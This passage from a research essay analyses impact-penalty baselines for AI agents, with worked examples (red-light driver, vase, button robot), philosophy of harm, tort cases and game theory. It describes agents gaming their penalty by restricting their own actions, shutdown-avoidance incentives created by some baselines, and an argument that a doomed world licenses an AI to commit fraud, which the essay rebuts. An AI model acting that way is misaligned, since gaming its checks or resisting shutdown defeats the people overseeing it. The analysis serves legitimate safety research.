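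Another commenter, adamShimi, asked why the agent can't compare both options in $s_1$ with the current state, in which the pedestrian is alive. That would make running the light much worse than braking. TurnTrout replied that he liked this baseline a lot but that it creates strong incentives to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now, so letting someone switch it off would be a large loss compared with the present. The proposal also shares a fault with the starting-state baseline, though on a smaller scale, because it penalizes the agent for any change, even one that someone else makes.

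### Why rollouts don't help

Inaction rollouts work for the vase dropped from a high-rise building, because the agent can do nothing once the vase is falling. The driving agent can still brake, but in the rollout it does nothing. By the time it reaches the light, it has already received the penalty, and preventing the death doesn't cancel any of it.

Without rollouts, the result is worse because the agent incurs almost no penalty at either step. When the car starts moving, the pedestrian is unharmed and the agent can still stop, so a measure of the agent's options barely changes. At the light, the penalty compares the agent's action with doing nothing, which also kills the pedestrian.

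If a designer counted gains as negative penalties, so that braking cancelled the agent's penalty of 30, the agent would also be rewarded for preventing any other loss, for example by stopping somebody from eating a sandwich.

In *All's Well That Ends Well*, Griffin, Skalse and colleagues penalise changes in the deviation, so a later fall in the deviation offsets the penalty for an earlier rise. Combined with an inaction baseline, this kind of penalty would work well for the driver, because stopping at the light leaves the pedestrian alive. But it would also cancel the penalty for rescuing a vase if the agent put the vase back on the conveyor belt.

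Lindner and colleagues object that the rollouts assume the agent does nothing after its action. An agent may jump, for example, but the rollout doesn't let it plan its landing. They suggest rollouts that follow some other policy, such as the agent's current one. In the red-light example, an agent that plans to stop would then incur no penalty for setting off, because its rollout would contain no collision.

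However, the agent may not keep to the plan. In $s_1$, the baseline rollout still has the agent doing nothing and the pedestrian dying. Running the light adds no further penalty and saves time, so an agent that reconsiders at that point will drive on. With a truncated measure, a device that forced the agent to brake would have raised its earlier self's total from 20 to 50.

### The open door and the rescued vase

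Krakovna and colleagues use a milder case to argue against the stepwise baseline. In their example, the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the front door after going out. When the agent opens the door, the rollout predicts the broken vase and the agent incurs the penalty. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default, so closing the door takes extra effort and no longer reduces the penalty. The agent therefore leaves the door open. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna added that the stepwise baseline would penalise closing the door. The inaction baseline compares the outcome with a world in which the agent never opened the door, so the agent has a reason to close it.

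The car itself kills the pedestrian, but in the door example the wind breaks the vase while the agent is elsewhere. A rule that held the agent responsible only for damage it directly causes would not cover the door example. The inaction baseline covers both because it compares outcomes, regardless of who or what causes them.

Stopping at the light, closing the door, and putting the rescued vase back on the conveyor belt are all cases of offsetting. The inaction baseline can give the agent an incentive to do each of them, and the stepwise baseline removes that incentive.

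Vika describes this as a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. An agent with no incentive to undo its actions won't put the vase back on the belt, but it also won't repair harm it has caused. The starting-state baseline avoids the tradeoff, because the vase is whole and the pedestrian is alive at the start, but it encourages the agent to interfere with everything else that changes.

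Whether people want an effect undone depends on whether it is part of the task. The baseline doesn't contain that information, so Vika leaves the distinction to the task reward.

When Krakovna wrote the paper on relative reachability, she concluded that the stepwise baseline was clearly better because it kept the agent from putting the vase back. By the May 2021 interview, she no longer thought the stepwise baseline was a good idea. She preferred something closer to the inaction baseline, but said she had no good answer about which baseline was right.

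Naiff and Goel consider a compromise in which the agent chooses a plan for a fixed number of steps, rather than one action at a time, and the penalty compares the plan with doing nothing over the same period. The agent then has an incentive to undo its effects within the period but not after it. They think even unwanted offsetting may not be too bad in the short term, but that reversing changes made long ago can cause severe harm, since people may have made decisions based on those changes.

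In the red light example, the compromise works if the period begins while the car is parked and ends after the light. If a new period begins in $s_1$, the baseline includes the collision again. On a long drive, nearly every period begins while the car is moving. The compromise therefore suits tasks with frequent safe stopping points, where the stepwise baseline already does the least damage.

### An agent at odds with its later self

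In a comment on Vika's post, Armstrong also objected that the stepwise baseline makes an agent time-inconsistent. He means that the agent would give up some reward now to restrict its later choices. Someone could exploit this by selling the agent a restriction that doesn't benefit it.

His example is a robot on a grid with a blue button and a red button. The robot gets a reward the first time it stands on the blue button. It gets no reward for reaching the red button, but doing so is the auxiliary goal in an attainable utility penalty. The robot therefore incurs a penalty whenever a step makes the red button easier or harder to reach than standing still would.

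The blue button is eight steps away. On the direct route, the robot starts seven steps from the red button, comes within three steps of it, and ends up seven steps away again. The best discounted score on the auxiliary goal rises from $\gamma^7$ to $\gamma^3$ and falls back, so the penalties add up to

$$2(\gamma^3 - \gamma^7).$$

The robot can also take a detour of 46 steps that stays further from the red button. Or, before it leaves, it can block itself from moving south for a while, with the penalty for doing so as the only drawback. It has to move south to reach the red button, so it can't reach the button during the block. If the block lasts long enough, walking past the button no longer changes how soon the robot could reach it.

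Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward is 1, and the block lasts fourteen turns. The direct route earns $0.43$ in discounted reward but incurs $0.50$ in penalties, so the robot scores higher by staying where it is. The detour earns less than $0.01$ and incurs $0.87$ in penalties. If the robot blocks itself, it can't reach the red button before turn fifteen. It incurs a single penalty of $\gamma^7 - \gamma^{15}$, or $0.27$, for doing so, and then takes the direct route for a net total of $0.16$.

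The robot was never trying to reach the red button. It gives up the ability to go there only because the penalty depends on what it *could* do. Blocking itself changes the penalty calculation without making the world safer, and the robot then takes the route that the penalty had discouraged.

Stuart Armstrong's *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020) shows that the inconsistency comes from how the penalty measures impact, not from the stepwise baseline starting afresh at every step. Relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent could achieve with the best use of its available actions, so the agent can change the result by removing some of those actions. This also happens with the starting-state and inaction baselines. If the penalty depends only on the environment and on the actual and baseline states, it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent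 has no reason to restrict its later choices.

Armstrong adds that the robot could also be described as having entered a state in which moving south has the same effect as doing nothing, rather than as having lost the ability to move south. On that description, its set of actions never changes and the robot is formally consistent. But under either description, it still puts itself in that state to reduce its penalty.

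A reader, sudhanshu_kasewa, doubted that an action such as an agent breaking its own legs could be free and outside the model. The reader argued that leaving such an action out of the model of the environment is a separate mistake from specifying the reward badly. The reader also observed that whether the trick works depends on who calculates the penalty. If an outside system calculates it as though the agent had never restricted itself, the agent gains nothing from the restriction. But if the system relies on the agent's own account of what it can do, the agent could promise never to take any high-impact action, and the system would leave those actions out of the calculation.

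This reply limits Armstrong's argument but doesn't defeat it. An outside system would have to distinguish a restriction the agent adopted to reduce its penalty from a real loss of ability, such as a broken arm, which the penalty should count.

An agent's incentive to change the comparison can sometimes improve safety. Before leaving A, the driving agent could fit a brake that stops the car whenever the agent does nothing. The rollout from the moving car would then end with the car stopped and the pedestrian alive, so setting off would incur no penalty for a death. At the light, running over the pedestrian would depart from the baseline and incur a penalty of 30. The agent would fit the brake to reduce its penalty, but doing so would also make the car safer. The robot with the buttons also lowers its penalty by changing the comparison, but without any safety benefit.

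### Restarting the baseline at each reward

Vika's fallback is a hybrid of the inaction and stepwise baselines. It works like the inaction baseline but restarts whenever the agent receives its task reward, whereas the stepwise baseline restarts at every step. The agent compares the world with a forecast of what would have followed from the last rewarded state if it had done nothing. Vika explained this in a comment correcting a summary in which the agent compared the world with the last rewarded state itself, which would bring back the problems of the starting-state baseline.

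The hybrid handles the examples she designed it for. The driving agent earns its reward only at B, so the baseline at the red light still has the car parked at A, and so the agent stops. The agent on its way to the store closes the door for the same reason. In the conveyor belt example, the agent gets its reward when it rescues the vase, and from then on the baseline contains an intact vase.

Vika's condition that the agent receives no small rewards for progress is hard to meet in continuous control tasks. Suppose a taxi earns a reward for every kilometre. At the first marker, the baseline resets while the taxi is moving, so the new baseline soon includes a crash that would spill the passenger's coffee. The agent therefore isn't penalised for spilling the coffee during the next kilometre. The same thing happens at the second marker. A reward that arrives only when the taxi has parked at its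 destination avoids this. The hybrid therefore works only if rewards arrive when doing nothing is safe, and leaving out rewards for progress doesn't guarantee that.

Vika adds inaction rollouts at each restart and at the end of the task to catch effects that outlast the reward. Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, gives the example of an agent that builds a nuclear power plant that causes pollution, which people want the agent to clean up. If the reward arrives when the plant starts running, the rollout predicts the pollution and the agent is penalized for it, so the agent has a reason to fit filters before then. After the restart, the pollution is part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to clean it up, just as the driver had no reason to brake.

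The inaction baseline also requires the agent to track time, because the comparison depends on how many steps have passed since the start. This breaks the Markov property, the assumption in standard reinforcement learning that the present state contains everything relevant. With the hybrid, the agent must also remember the state in which it last received a reward. For the inaction baseline, Vika suggests picking one baseline state at random from the forecast of doing nothing, or calculating a single penalty at the start by comparing the agent's whole plan with doing nothing. The single penalty would make the driver plan to stop at the light, but it requires a complete model of the environment, whereas an inaction rollout only requires a model of what happens after a no-op.

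Filan asked about tasks whose value lies almost entirely in their later consequences. If an AI finds a cure for cancer, people live longer and do things they otherwise couldn't, and nobody can list all of those effects in a reward function. Krakovna mentioned restarting the baseline when the task is complete, if the task has an end point. She said the idea felt "a bit hacky", and that separating the wanted consequences from the side effects might require information about human preferences.

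## Whether "it would have happened anyway" excuses a harm

When an impact penalty comes out at zero, the agent loses nothing by the act. It is tempting to go further and conclude that the act is permissible. If a disaster is on its way, the reasoning has four premises:

1. An act's impact is the difference between what follows from it and what would otherwise happen.
2. A disaster would otherwise happen.
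3. The disaster would erase the act's effects.
4. An act without impact needs no further justification.

If all four premises are true, an AI that expects an asteroid strike is permitted to defraud savers who would notice only after it hits. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say which premise is false.

### Impact and harm

With an inaction baseline, premise 1 is true by definition, because that is how the designers measure impact. It becomes a much stronger claim if impact is meant to stand for harm. Many philosophers do define harm by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. On the counterfactual comparative account, an event harms someone overall if and only if she would have been better off had it not occurred. This explains why death is bad for someone with happy years ahead of her but not for someone with only misery ahead.

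In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) gives an example that supports counting this way. Suppose you can save either one person's life or another person's arm. If you don't save the life, somebody else certainly will, but nobody else can save the arm. Parfit concludes that you should save the arm, since the first person will live whatever you do.

The account has trouble with what Parfit calls Case Two. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. Y hasn't made the man worse off, because the poison would have killed him anyway. (Parfit grants that he loses a few minutes of life, but thinks the painless death outweighs this.) X hasn't made him worse off either, because Y would still have killed him without the poison. So on this account neither of them harmed him, even though both set out to kill him and he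 is dead. Philosophers call this the preemption problem, because one cause acts before another that would have done similar damage.

Parfit keeps the account but argues that an act can be wrong not only because of its own effects but also because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. X and Y together harm the man, who would have lived if both had acted differently. Parfit counts only the smallest group of whom this is true, which excludes bystanders. The man would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire is not part of the group that harmed him because X and Y are the smallest such group.

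In Case Three, X again poisons the man. Y can save another person's life, but only by an act that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y would not have done this if the man had been healthy. Parfit thinks Y ought to do it and that X is the real murderer, since the man would have lived if X alone had acted differently.

Parfit's repair works only if somebody is responsible for the other threat. If an asteroid is certain to hit, no group of people or AIs could have kept the savers' money safe by acting differently, so his principles about harm give no reason to condemn a Ponzi scheme that the asteroid is certain to cut short.

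An impact penalty can miss a harm that another agent would have caused anyway. Suppose two AI agents clear the same forest, and each correctly predicts that the other would have cleared it without its help. If the loss of the forest counts as a deviation of 100, each agent still gets a penalty of zero, because the forest is also gone in its baseline. The deviation would be 100 if the designer compared the result with a world that contained neither agent. Parfit's Case One has the same structure, in which two people shoot a man at the same time and either shot would have killed him.

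AI companies have put similar reasoning into their safety policies. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall risk level and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a comparable clause with stricter conditions. OpenAI had to judge that lowering its requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If two companies each cite the other's release, they are in the position of the two shooters. OpenAI's last condition offers some protection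 against this, because two companies can't each have more protective safeguards than the other.

Preemption is even more awkward for the counterfactual account when the alternative is a worse act by the same agent. In an example from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, an angry man chokes a philosopher. Without the anger management classes he has been taking, he would have dismembered his victim instead. The account therefore implies that the choking does no overall harm.

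David Boonin accepts this result. He compares it to a case where a police officer is about to write you a $25 parking ticket, but instead takes four quarters from your unlocked car and feeds the meter. Boonin argues that if the officer was never going to simply walk away, taking the coins doesn't harm you. Critics reply that the attacker could have left the philosopher alone, even if he wouldn't have. Because he had that option, it is hard to deny that the choking harms his victim.

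Neil Feit, another defender, extends Parfit's idea from acts to events. He suggests that the choking and the attacker's fits of rage together harm the philosopher, though the choking alone does not. The critics find this strained because the rage doesn't guarantee a dismemberment, since the philosopher might have been good at escaping, and because his proposal still implies that the choking itself is harmless.

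The car on the winding road raises the same difficulty. The stepwise baseline compares the passenger's broken arm with a crash, but the agent could have avoided both by steering gently. The passenger would therefore not accept the excuse that a crash would have been worse.

Philosophers have proposed several solutions. Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends a version of the counterfactual account on which, as the title suggests, an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than if the agent had done nothing. The choking is then a harm, because the philosopher would have been unhurt if the attacker had done nothing. But impact penalties already compare acts with doing nothing, which is why the baseline on the winding road includes the crash. A plain comparison with doing nothing doesn't settle Case Two either, since the poison kills the man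 if Y does nothing.

Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that Immerman's version of the account fails when an agent performs several acts at once. Impact penalties have a related limitation. A no-op replaces everything the agent does in a time step, so the penalty applies to simultaneous acts only as a group.

*The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* attributes the problem to judging every act by the same criterion. It proposes that only some alternatives are relevant to what is at stake for a person in a given situation. For the passenger, the relevant alternative would presumably be gentle steering. But someone would have to tell the AI which alternatives are relevant, and designers turned to impact penalties partly to avoid giving such guidance.

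Other philosophers replace the counterfactual test with a causal one, on which an event harms a person if it causes her to be worse off. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a version with a historical baseline, which compares how the person is doing after the event with how she was doing before it. On this view, Y harms the poisoned man, who was alive until Y killed him. But a historical baseline can miss harms that prevent an improvement. If somebody intercepts the medicine that would have cured a patient, she may be no worse off than she was the day before.

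None of these accounts is generally accepted. Premise 1 is therefore safe to use for calculating a penalty, but it is doubtful as a rule for deciding who has harmed whom.

### How certain the disaster has to be

Forecasts leave some chance that the disaster won't come, and Parfit objects to treating very small chances as if they were zero. He says it may be irrational for most of us to worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not for a nuclear engineer to worry about the same chance of killing a million. The same reasoning applies to an agent that is 99.9999% sure an asteroid will destroy the Earth. If one of its acts will kill a million people if the Earth survives, the expected toll of that act is one death.

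Parfit adds that small chances also matter when people take them many times. Suppose a thousand agents each act on a 99.9% certain forecast of a separate local disaster. On average, one of the disasters will not happen, and the probability that at least one will not happen is about 63%. Each agent had good grounds to ignore the harm it was doing, but someone will probably suffer a harm that would not have happened anyway.

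Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, provide an example of how much an assumption of certain failure can carry. They begin with a rock climber who, you are completely convinced, will fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk. The chalk will help her to climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI:

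1. A safety failure will certainly occur.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the outcome to expect.
3. With safety measures, AI will probably be more powerful when it first fails.
4. You shouldn't do something if you expect it to make things go worse.

They conclude that safety measures can be actively dangerous. They call this surprising and present it as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up one of the premises.

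Suppose a fall from four feet does 1 unit of harm and a fall from near the top does 100. If the climber is certain to fall, the chalk raises the expected harm from 1 to 100. If the chalk gives her an even chance of finishing the climb, it still raises the expected harm to 50. Leaving aside the value of reaching the top, the chalk is worth giving only if it cuts the chance of a fall below 1%. If the higher fall did 5 units of harm, cutting the chance below 20% would be enough. So when the later failure is far worse than the earlier one, the argument can hold even if there is a good deal of doubt about whether she will fall. The first premise, that she is certain to fall, makes the calculation unnecessary because you no longer need to know how well the chalk works.

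Cappelen and colleagues give reasons for expecting failure. Safety measures depend on fallible people and devices, and the last steps towards perfect safety are the hardest. Even if safety keeps pace with danger on average, it may briefly fall behind. These reasons support a high probability of failure over a long enough period, but they don't establish that a particular failure will happen on a particular date, and premise 2 needs something close to that.

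Someone certain of doom could also draw the opposite conclusion. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously save the village anyway. By the same reasoning, someone who is sure that AI will end the world still has reason to spare people whatever horrors they can before then.

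In reply, Cappelen and colleagues deny that anyone can be completely sure of such an ending, since a superintelligent AI might ignore people as people ignore ants. This is compatible with their first premise, because they define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths, which is far short of the end of the world. But it also counts against premise 2 in the argument for permission, because an agent may be nearly certain that something terrible will happen and much less certain that nothing will be left.

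They add that even a certain disaster may not have a fixed date. If AI seems safe, it may attract more funding, and the funding may bring the disaster forward. An act may also do this even if the agent expects the disaster to erase the act's effects. If the world is worth 1,000 a year while it lasts, an act that ends it a day earlier loses about 2.7 of that value, however ruined everything is afterwards. Premise 2 must therefore be that the disaster would come at the same time and with the same probability whatever the agent did.

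### Whether the disaster erases the effects

Premise 2 is about the world without the act, while premise 3 requires the disaster to strike in the world with it. A disaster that is prevented erases no harm. In Armstrong's example, the laser destroys the asteroid, so the savers are still there to ask for their money. Premise 2 may be true of the agent's baseline in such a case, but premise 3 is false of the actual world. Many of the cases in which it is a mistake to ignore erased harms are ones where premise 2 is true and premise 3 is false.

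When disaster is very likely whatever an agent does, people can be tempted to consider desperate measures, as happened in an online discussion among people who expected AI to kill everyone. One participant suggested putting researchers in pairs, letting one stimulate the other's pleasure centres through an electrode, and giving them free access to methamphetamine and LSD, but admitted that this was unlikely to succeed. Someone replied by asking whether the plan was really to do the bad thing and then, almost certainly, have everybody die anyway.

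The reply added that the worlds that survive are not the ones containing unethical plans with no visible chance of working. It urged the participant to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for the first signs of good luck. It also said that people who throw away their ethics wrongly assume they must be getting something in return.

If nothing anyone does now makes a lasting difference in the doomed worlds, then all of an act's lasting effects are in the worlds that survive. The appeal to doom is therefore a reason to judge the act by its effects in those worlds.

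An act can also change how likely survival is. Suppose the world has a 1% chance of surviving, and a surviving world is worth 1,000,000. A scandal that scares off helpers and lowers the chance to 0.99% reduces expected value by 100, even though disaster would have wiped out the scandal itself 99 times in 100. An agent that treats the disaster as a fixed part of its forecast will miss this loss.

The reply is limited because it rests on a claim about what works. Where survival depends on trust and cooperation, people who abandon their ethics may well do more harm than good. But an AI facing an asteroid impact may be unable to affect the odds, and a harmful plan sometimes improves them. The reply is a good reason to distrust a plan that is both unethical and hopeless. It doesn't show that an agent that correctly regards its harm as erased is mistaken about the consequences.

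### From no impact to permission

Even if the act has no impact, the argument still needs premise 4, which researchers who work on impact penalties don't claim. In the discussion of baselines, adamShimi asked Vika whether an impact measure should also put a value on the baseline, since the baseline is sometimes what should happen and sometimes what should not, such as the death of the pedestrian. Vika answered that the baseline indicates "what happens by default", not what should happen. Specifying what should happen usually requires designers to supply information about the particular environment, which impact measures are meant to avoid. TurnTrout also asked how one would know what should happen.

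adamShimi was not quite satisfied, and wrote that killing a person through inaction seems intuitively different from sparing one through inaction. Vika replied that impact measures don't consider such judgements. She thought that the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would persist without it.

It does persist in the red-light example. One can say, without using the word, that the agent set a car in motion, that the car hit a pedestrian, and that the agent could have prevented this by braking. That description contains everything people would hold against a driver.

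If the baseline carries no judgement about what should happen, an agent earns no moral credit for matching it, so Vika's answer removes the support for premise 4. But an agent that maximises its task reward minus an impact penalty chooses actions by those two quantities alone. When the penalty is zero, it does whatever earns the most task reward. In practice, the absence of impact works as permission, even though the designers never endorsed that step. If there is another reason against the act, they have to put it into the task reward or a separate rule.

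There is often another reason. The AI that runs the Ponzi scheme lies to its customers when they hand over their money, and they would object to the lie even if they died before losing anything by it. Or suppose a man will die of a snakebite in a minute, and a passer-by painlessly kills him for his watch. The man loses only a minute of life and a watch he could no longer use, but few people would accept that the killing therefore needs no justification. In Parfit's Case Three, by contrast, Y has a justification, because he saves someone's life.

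Premise 4 is most plausible to consequentialists, who hold that only outcomes matter. But Parfit argues that everyone, including consequentialists, should consider what people do together as well as individual acts. People who believe in rights or duties of honesty have further reasons to reject the premise. It is the weakest of the four because it remains doubtful even when the forecast is perfect.

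### Doomed victims in court

When a victim was about to suffer a similar loss anyway, judges generally ask whether the defendant did wrong before they ask how much the victim lost as a result. The impending loss matters mainly to the second question.

The best-known example is the New Hampshire Supreme Court's *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co.* (1932). A 14-year-old boy sitting on a girder about nineteen feet above the floor of a public bridge lost his balance and grabbed an electric wire to save himself. The wires over the bridge normally carried no current in the daytime, but this one was live, and it killed him. A jury failed to agree on a verdict, and the company argued that the case should never have gone to a jury.

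The company said it owed no care to boys who climbed the girders without any right to be there. The New Hampshire Supreme Court disagreed. Boys had played there for years, and the company's own foreman had once complained about them to the city marshal. The company also knew that the wires might become live at any time, so it had to take precautions before that happened. Whether the company owed the boy care did not depend on whether he would have survived his fall.

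The fall did matter to the damages. As Casebriefs' *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Elec. Co* summarises the rule, a jury must decide whether damages are available when the victim would have died or suffered serious injury regardless of the negligence. If the fall would probably have killed the boy, his lost life and earnings had no value to compensate, though the company might still owe something for any pain from the shock. If the fall would have crippled him, the jury had to value the life he would have had with those injuries. Liability and damages are not fully separate here, because a negligence claim fails if there is no damage to compensate. But a finding that the boy would have died anyway would not have made the wiring any less careless.

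The claimant in *Jobling v Associated Dairies Ltd* (1981) slipped at work in 1973 and injured his back, for which his employers were liable. By 1976 he could do only sedentary work. That year he developed a neck disease, unrelated to the accident, which by itself left him completely unfit for work. The trial judge put his earnings from then on at £13,650 and awarded him half, £6,825, because the back injury had halved his earning capacity. The Court of Appeal struck out the award, and the House of Lords agreed, because from the end of 1976 he would have earned nothing even with a healthy back.

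Lord Wilberforce based this on what lawyers call the vicissitudes of life. Courts already reduce awards for future earnings because the victim might have fallen ill anyway. If the victim has fallen ill by the time of the trial, the court need not estimate that risk, on the principle that "the court should not speculate when it knows". He admitted that the argument was somewhat circular, since a discount for possible illness is fair only if actual illness should count as well. He also doubted that any universally fair rule existed for such cases.

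An earlier decision, *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), reached the opposite result. A careless driver injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot the same leg, which surgeons then had to amputate. The driver still had to pay for the original disability. LawTeacher's *Jobling v Associated Dairies*, updated in March 2026, describes the 1981 ruling as still good law in England and Wales and *Baker* as confined to its own facts, where the later event was also a wrong. The difference resembles Parfit's treatment of X and Y. If each wrongdoer could use the other's act as an excuse, the victim might not get full compensation from either.

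Lawyers still disagree about natural threats. Dillof (2014), in *Doomed Steamers and Merged Fires*, imagines a teacher who is permanently disabled because a taxi driver drove carelessly. It is settled that if the teacher already had an untreatable cancer that would have forced him to retire in six months, the driver owes six months' wages. In another version, the teacher was healthy but on his way to a cruise ship that later sank with everyone on board. Dillof takes the minority view that this should also reduce the damages, provided that the teacher would have suffered the same harm without the accident. He would have lost the same wages by drowning, but presumably would not have suffered the same pain.

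In both the dispute over the ship and *Dillon*, the defendant was careless before anyone knew about the danger. An AI that harms people *because* it foresees a disaster is more like someone who sees the boy falling and switches on the current. Under ordinary criminal law, that person would be guilty of homicide, even if the boy had only a second to live.

Courts also calculate the loss after the event, whereas an agent calculates its penalty before acting. A court that could sit afterwards would award nothing if the asteroid had hit and the full loss if it had missed, so its award would match the agent's penalty on average if the agent's forecast was accurate. An agent that overestimates the chance of a hit incurs too small a penalty, but its error would not affect the court's award.

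## Last-period problems in game theory and how far the comparison holds

In a last-period problem, no later round remains in which to punish bad behaviour, so one reason to behave well disappears. For example, a tenant who already has his deposit back and leaves town tomorrow has less reason to clean the oven. An agent whose impact penalty ignores everything after a disaster seems to be in the same position. Game theorists have worked out when the approach of a final round ruins cooperation, and economists have tested the results in experiments with students. The comparison with impact penalties holds well for harm that shows up only after the disaster, but much less well for everything before it.

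### How a known last round undoes cooperation

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. In one version, you get these points:

| | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 2 | 0 |
| **You defect** | 3 | 1 |

You get one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 2 they would each get by cooperating.

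Playing repeatedly offers a way out, because a player who defects today may face a partner who defects tomorrow. But suppose both players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. They can use backward induction, which means working out the last decision first and then reasoning back to the beginning:

1. In round ten there is no later round to worry about, so both players defect.
2. In round nine, each player knows that the other will defect in round ten whatever happens now. Cooperating can't earn a reward and defecting can't bring a punishment, so both defect.
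3. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one.

Each player ends up with 10 points instead of 20, and a game of a thousand rounds would go the same way. The argument assumes that both players care only about their own points, reason correctly, and know all this about each other.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that gossip about one another, includes a proof for a related game in which a donor can give up a payoff of $c$ to help someone else. If everyone will defect from the next round on, the donor's expected return from those rounds is the same whether or not the donor helps now. The donor therefore only compares $-c$ with 0, and refuses to help. For the same reason, the steps after a disaster don't affect a penalised agent's choice.

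In 1978, Reinhard Selten described a case where backward induction seems to lead to a bad strategy. A chain store has branches in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, the chain gets 5 and the rival gets 1. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

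In the last town the chain has no later rivals to deter, so it shares the market. The rival in the 19th town can predict this and knows that a price war there would deter nobody, and therefore enters too. By the same reasoning all 20 rivals enter and the chain gets 40. But if the chain fought the first three rivals and scared off the other seventeen, it would get 85. Selten accepted the logic of the induction, but wrote that in the chain's place he would try to scare off the early rivals, and that he would be very surprised if it didn't work. This conflict is called the chain-store paradox.

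### Why an impact penalty doesn't unravel

The chain's threat fails because each price war lowers the chain's payoff by 2 points, and near the end it has no reason to accept that loss. Punishing a defector in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on a player's later choice. An impact penalty doesn't, because a program subtracts it from the agent's reward according to a formula, whether or not anyone finds this worthwhile at the time.

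The disaster therefore weakens the penalty only for harm whose effects it would cut short. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that breaks a vase 300 steps before a certain disaster still incurs 95% of the full penalty. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, backward induction predicts defection with 300 rounds to go just as it does in the last round.

The unravelling could return if designers relied on threats as well as on the penalty. Suppose they plan to retrain any agent that misbehaves, but retraining takes a month of work. A week before the asteroid they wouldn't bother, so the plan wouldn't deter an agent that knows this. If the designers retrain agents only to secure good behaviour in the following month, the threat also fails a month earlier, because they can no longer influence how the agent behaves in the final month.

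Turner and colleagues' reason for penalising impact also depends on a later round, because they expect designers to keep correcting the agent's reward function. If a disaster leaves no time for another correction, the agent will get no new instructions and doesn't need to keep its options open for them. This weakens the case for the penalty, though the penalty still applies to whatever the agent breaks before the disaster.

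### An end that may come at any time

Two players who never know which round is the last can keep cooperating. Let $\delta$ be the continuation factor, which is how much a point in the next round is worth compared with a point now. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates gets 2 points in every round, while one who defects now gets 3 points once and 1 point in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

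$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \ge 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 1/2$. For other payoffs, let $T$ be the temptation to defect against a cooperator, $R$ the reward for mutual cooperation and $P$ the payoff when both defect. The condition is then

$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-P}.$$

No harsher threat would lower this threshold, because a player can always secure at least $P$ by defecting.

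The continuation factor $\delta$ combines impatience with the chance that the game continues. If a player discounts each successive round by a factor of $\gamma$ and a disaster ends the game with probability $h$ after each round, then $\delta = \gamma(1-h)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the players can keep cooperating only if $0.9(1-h) \ge 0.5$, so the risk of disaster can be at most about 44% per round.

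An impact penalty responds to the same risk more gradually. The table uses the formula for a constant risk of disaster, with $\gamma = 0.9$, to show how much of the full penalty for a lasting harm remains.

| Risk of disaster per round | Continuation factor | Can the players keep cooperating? | Share of the penalty that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | Yes | 100% |
| 10% | 0.81 | Yes | 53% |
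| 30% | 0.63 | Yes | 27% |
| 44% | 0.50 | Just | 20% |
| 60% | 0.36 | No | 16% |

At a risk of 30%, the players can still cooperate fully, although the penalty has shrunk to just over a quarter of its full size. At 60%, they cannot cooperate at all, but the agent still incurs a sixth of the full penalty.

Cooperation can also collapse long before the danger arrives. Suppose there is no risk of disaster for the first 49 rounds, and both players know that from round 50 on, the risk will be 60% after every round. Neither will cooperate from round 50 on, so neither loses anything by defecting in round 49, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round one. The reasoning works because cooperation is certain to end, even though disaster is not certain. By contrast, an impact penalty for a lasting harm in round one would shrink by at most 0.5%, because steps so far away carry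 no more than that share of the weight.

### How a little doubt restores cooperation

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that backward induction depends on each player being sure that the other is self-interested and will reason backwards from the end. They supposed instead that there is a small chance that a player follows tit-for-tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. A self-interested player then has a reason to act like a tit-for-tat player for a while, since being found out ends the other's cooperation. They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on the size of that chance, not on the length of the game, so the players cooperate for most of a long enough game.

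A simpler calculation shows why length matters. Suppose the game has $N$ rounds, and the other player follows tit-for-tat with probability $q$ and otherwise always defects. You could defect throughout. Or you could cooperate in round one, go on cooperating for as long as the other player does, and defect in the last round. Against a player who always defects, this plan costs you 1 point. Against tit-for-tat, it gains you $N-1$ points. The plan is therefore better if

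$$q(N-1) > 1-q, \quad\text{or}\quad q > \frac{1}{N}.$$

In a ten-round game, you need to think there is more than a 10% chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player, but in a hundred-round game anything over 1% is enough.

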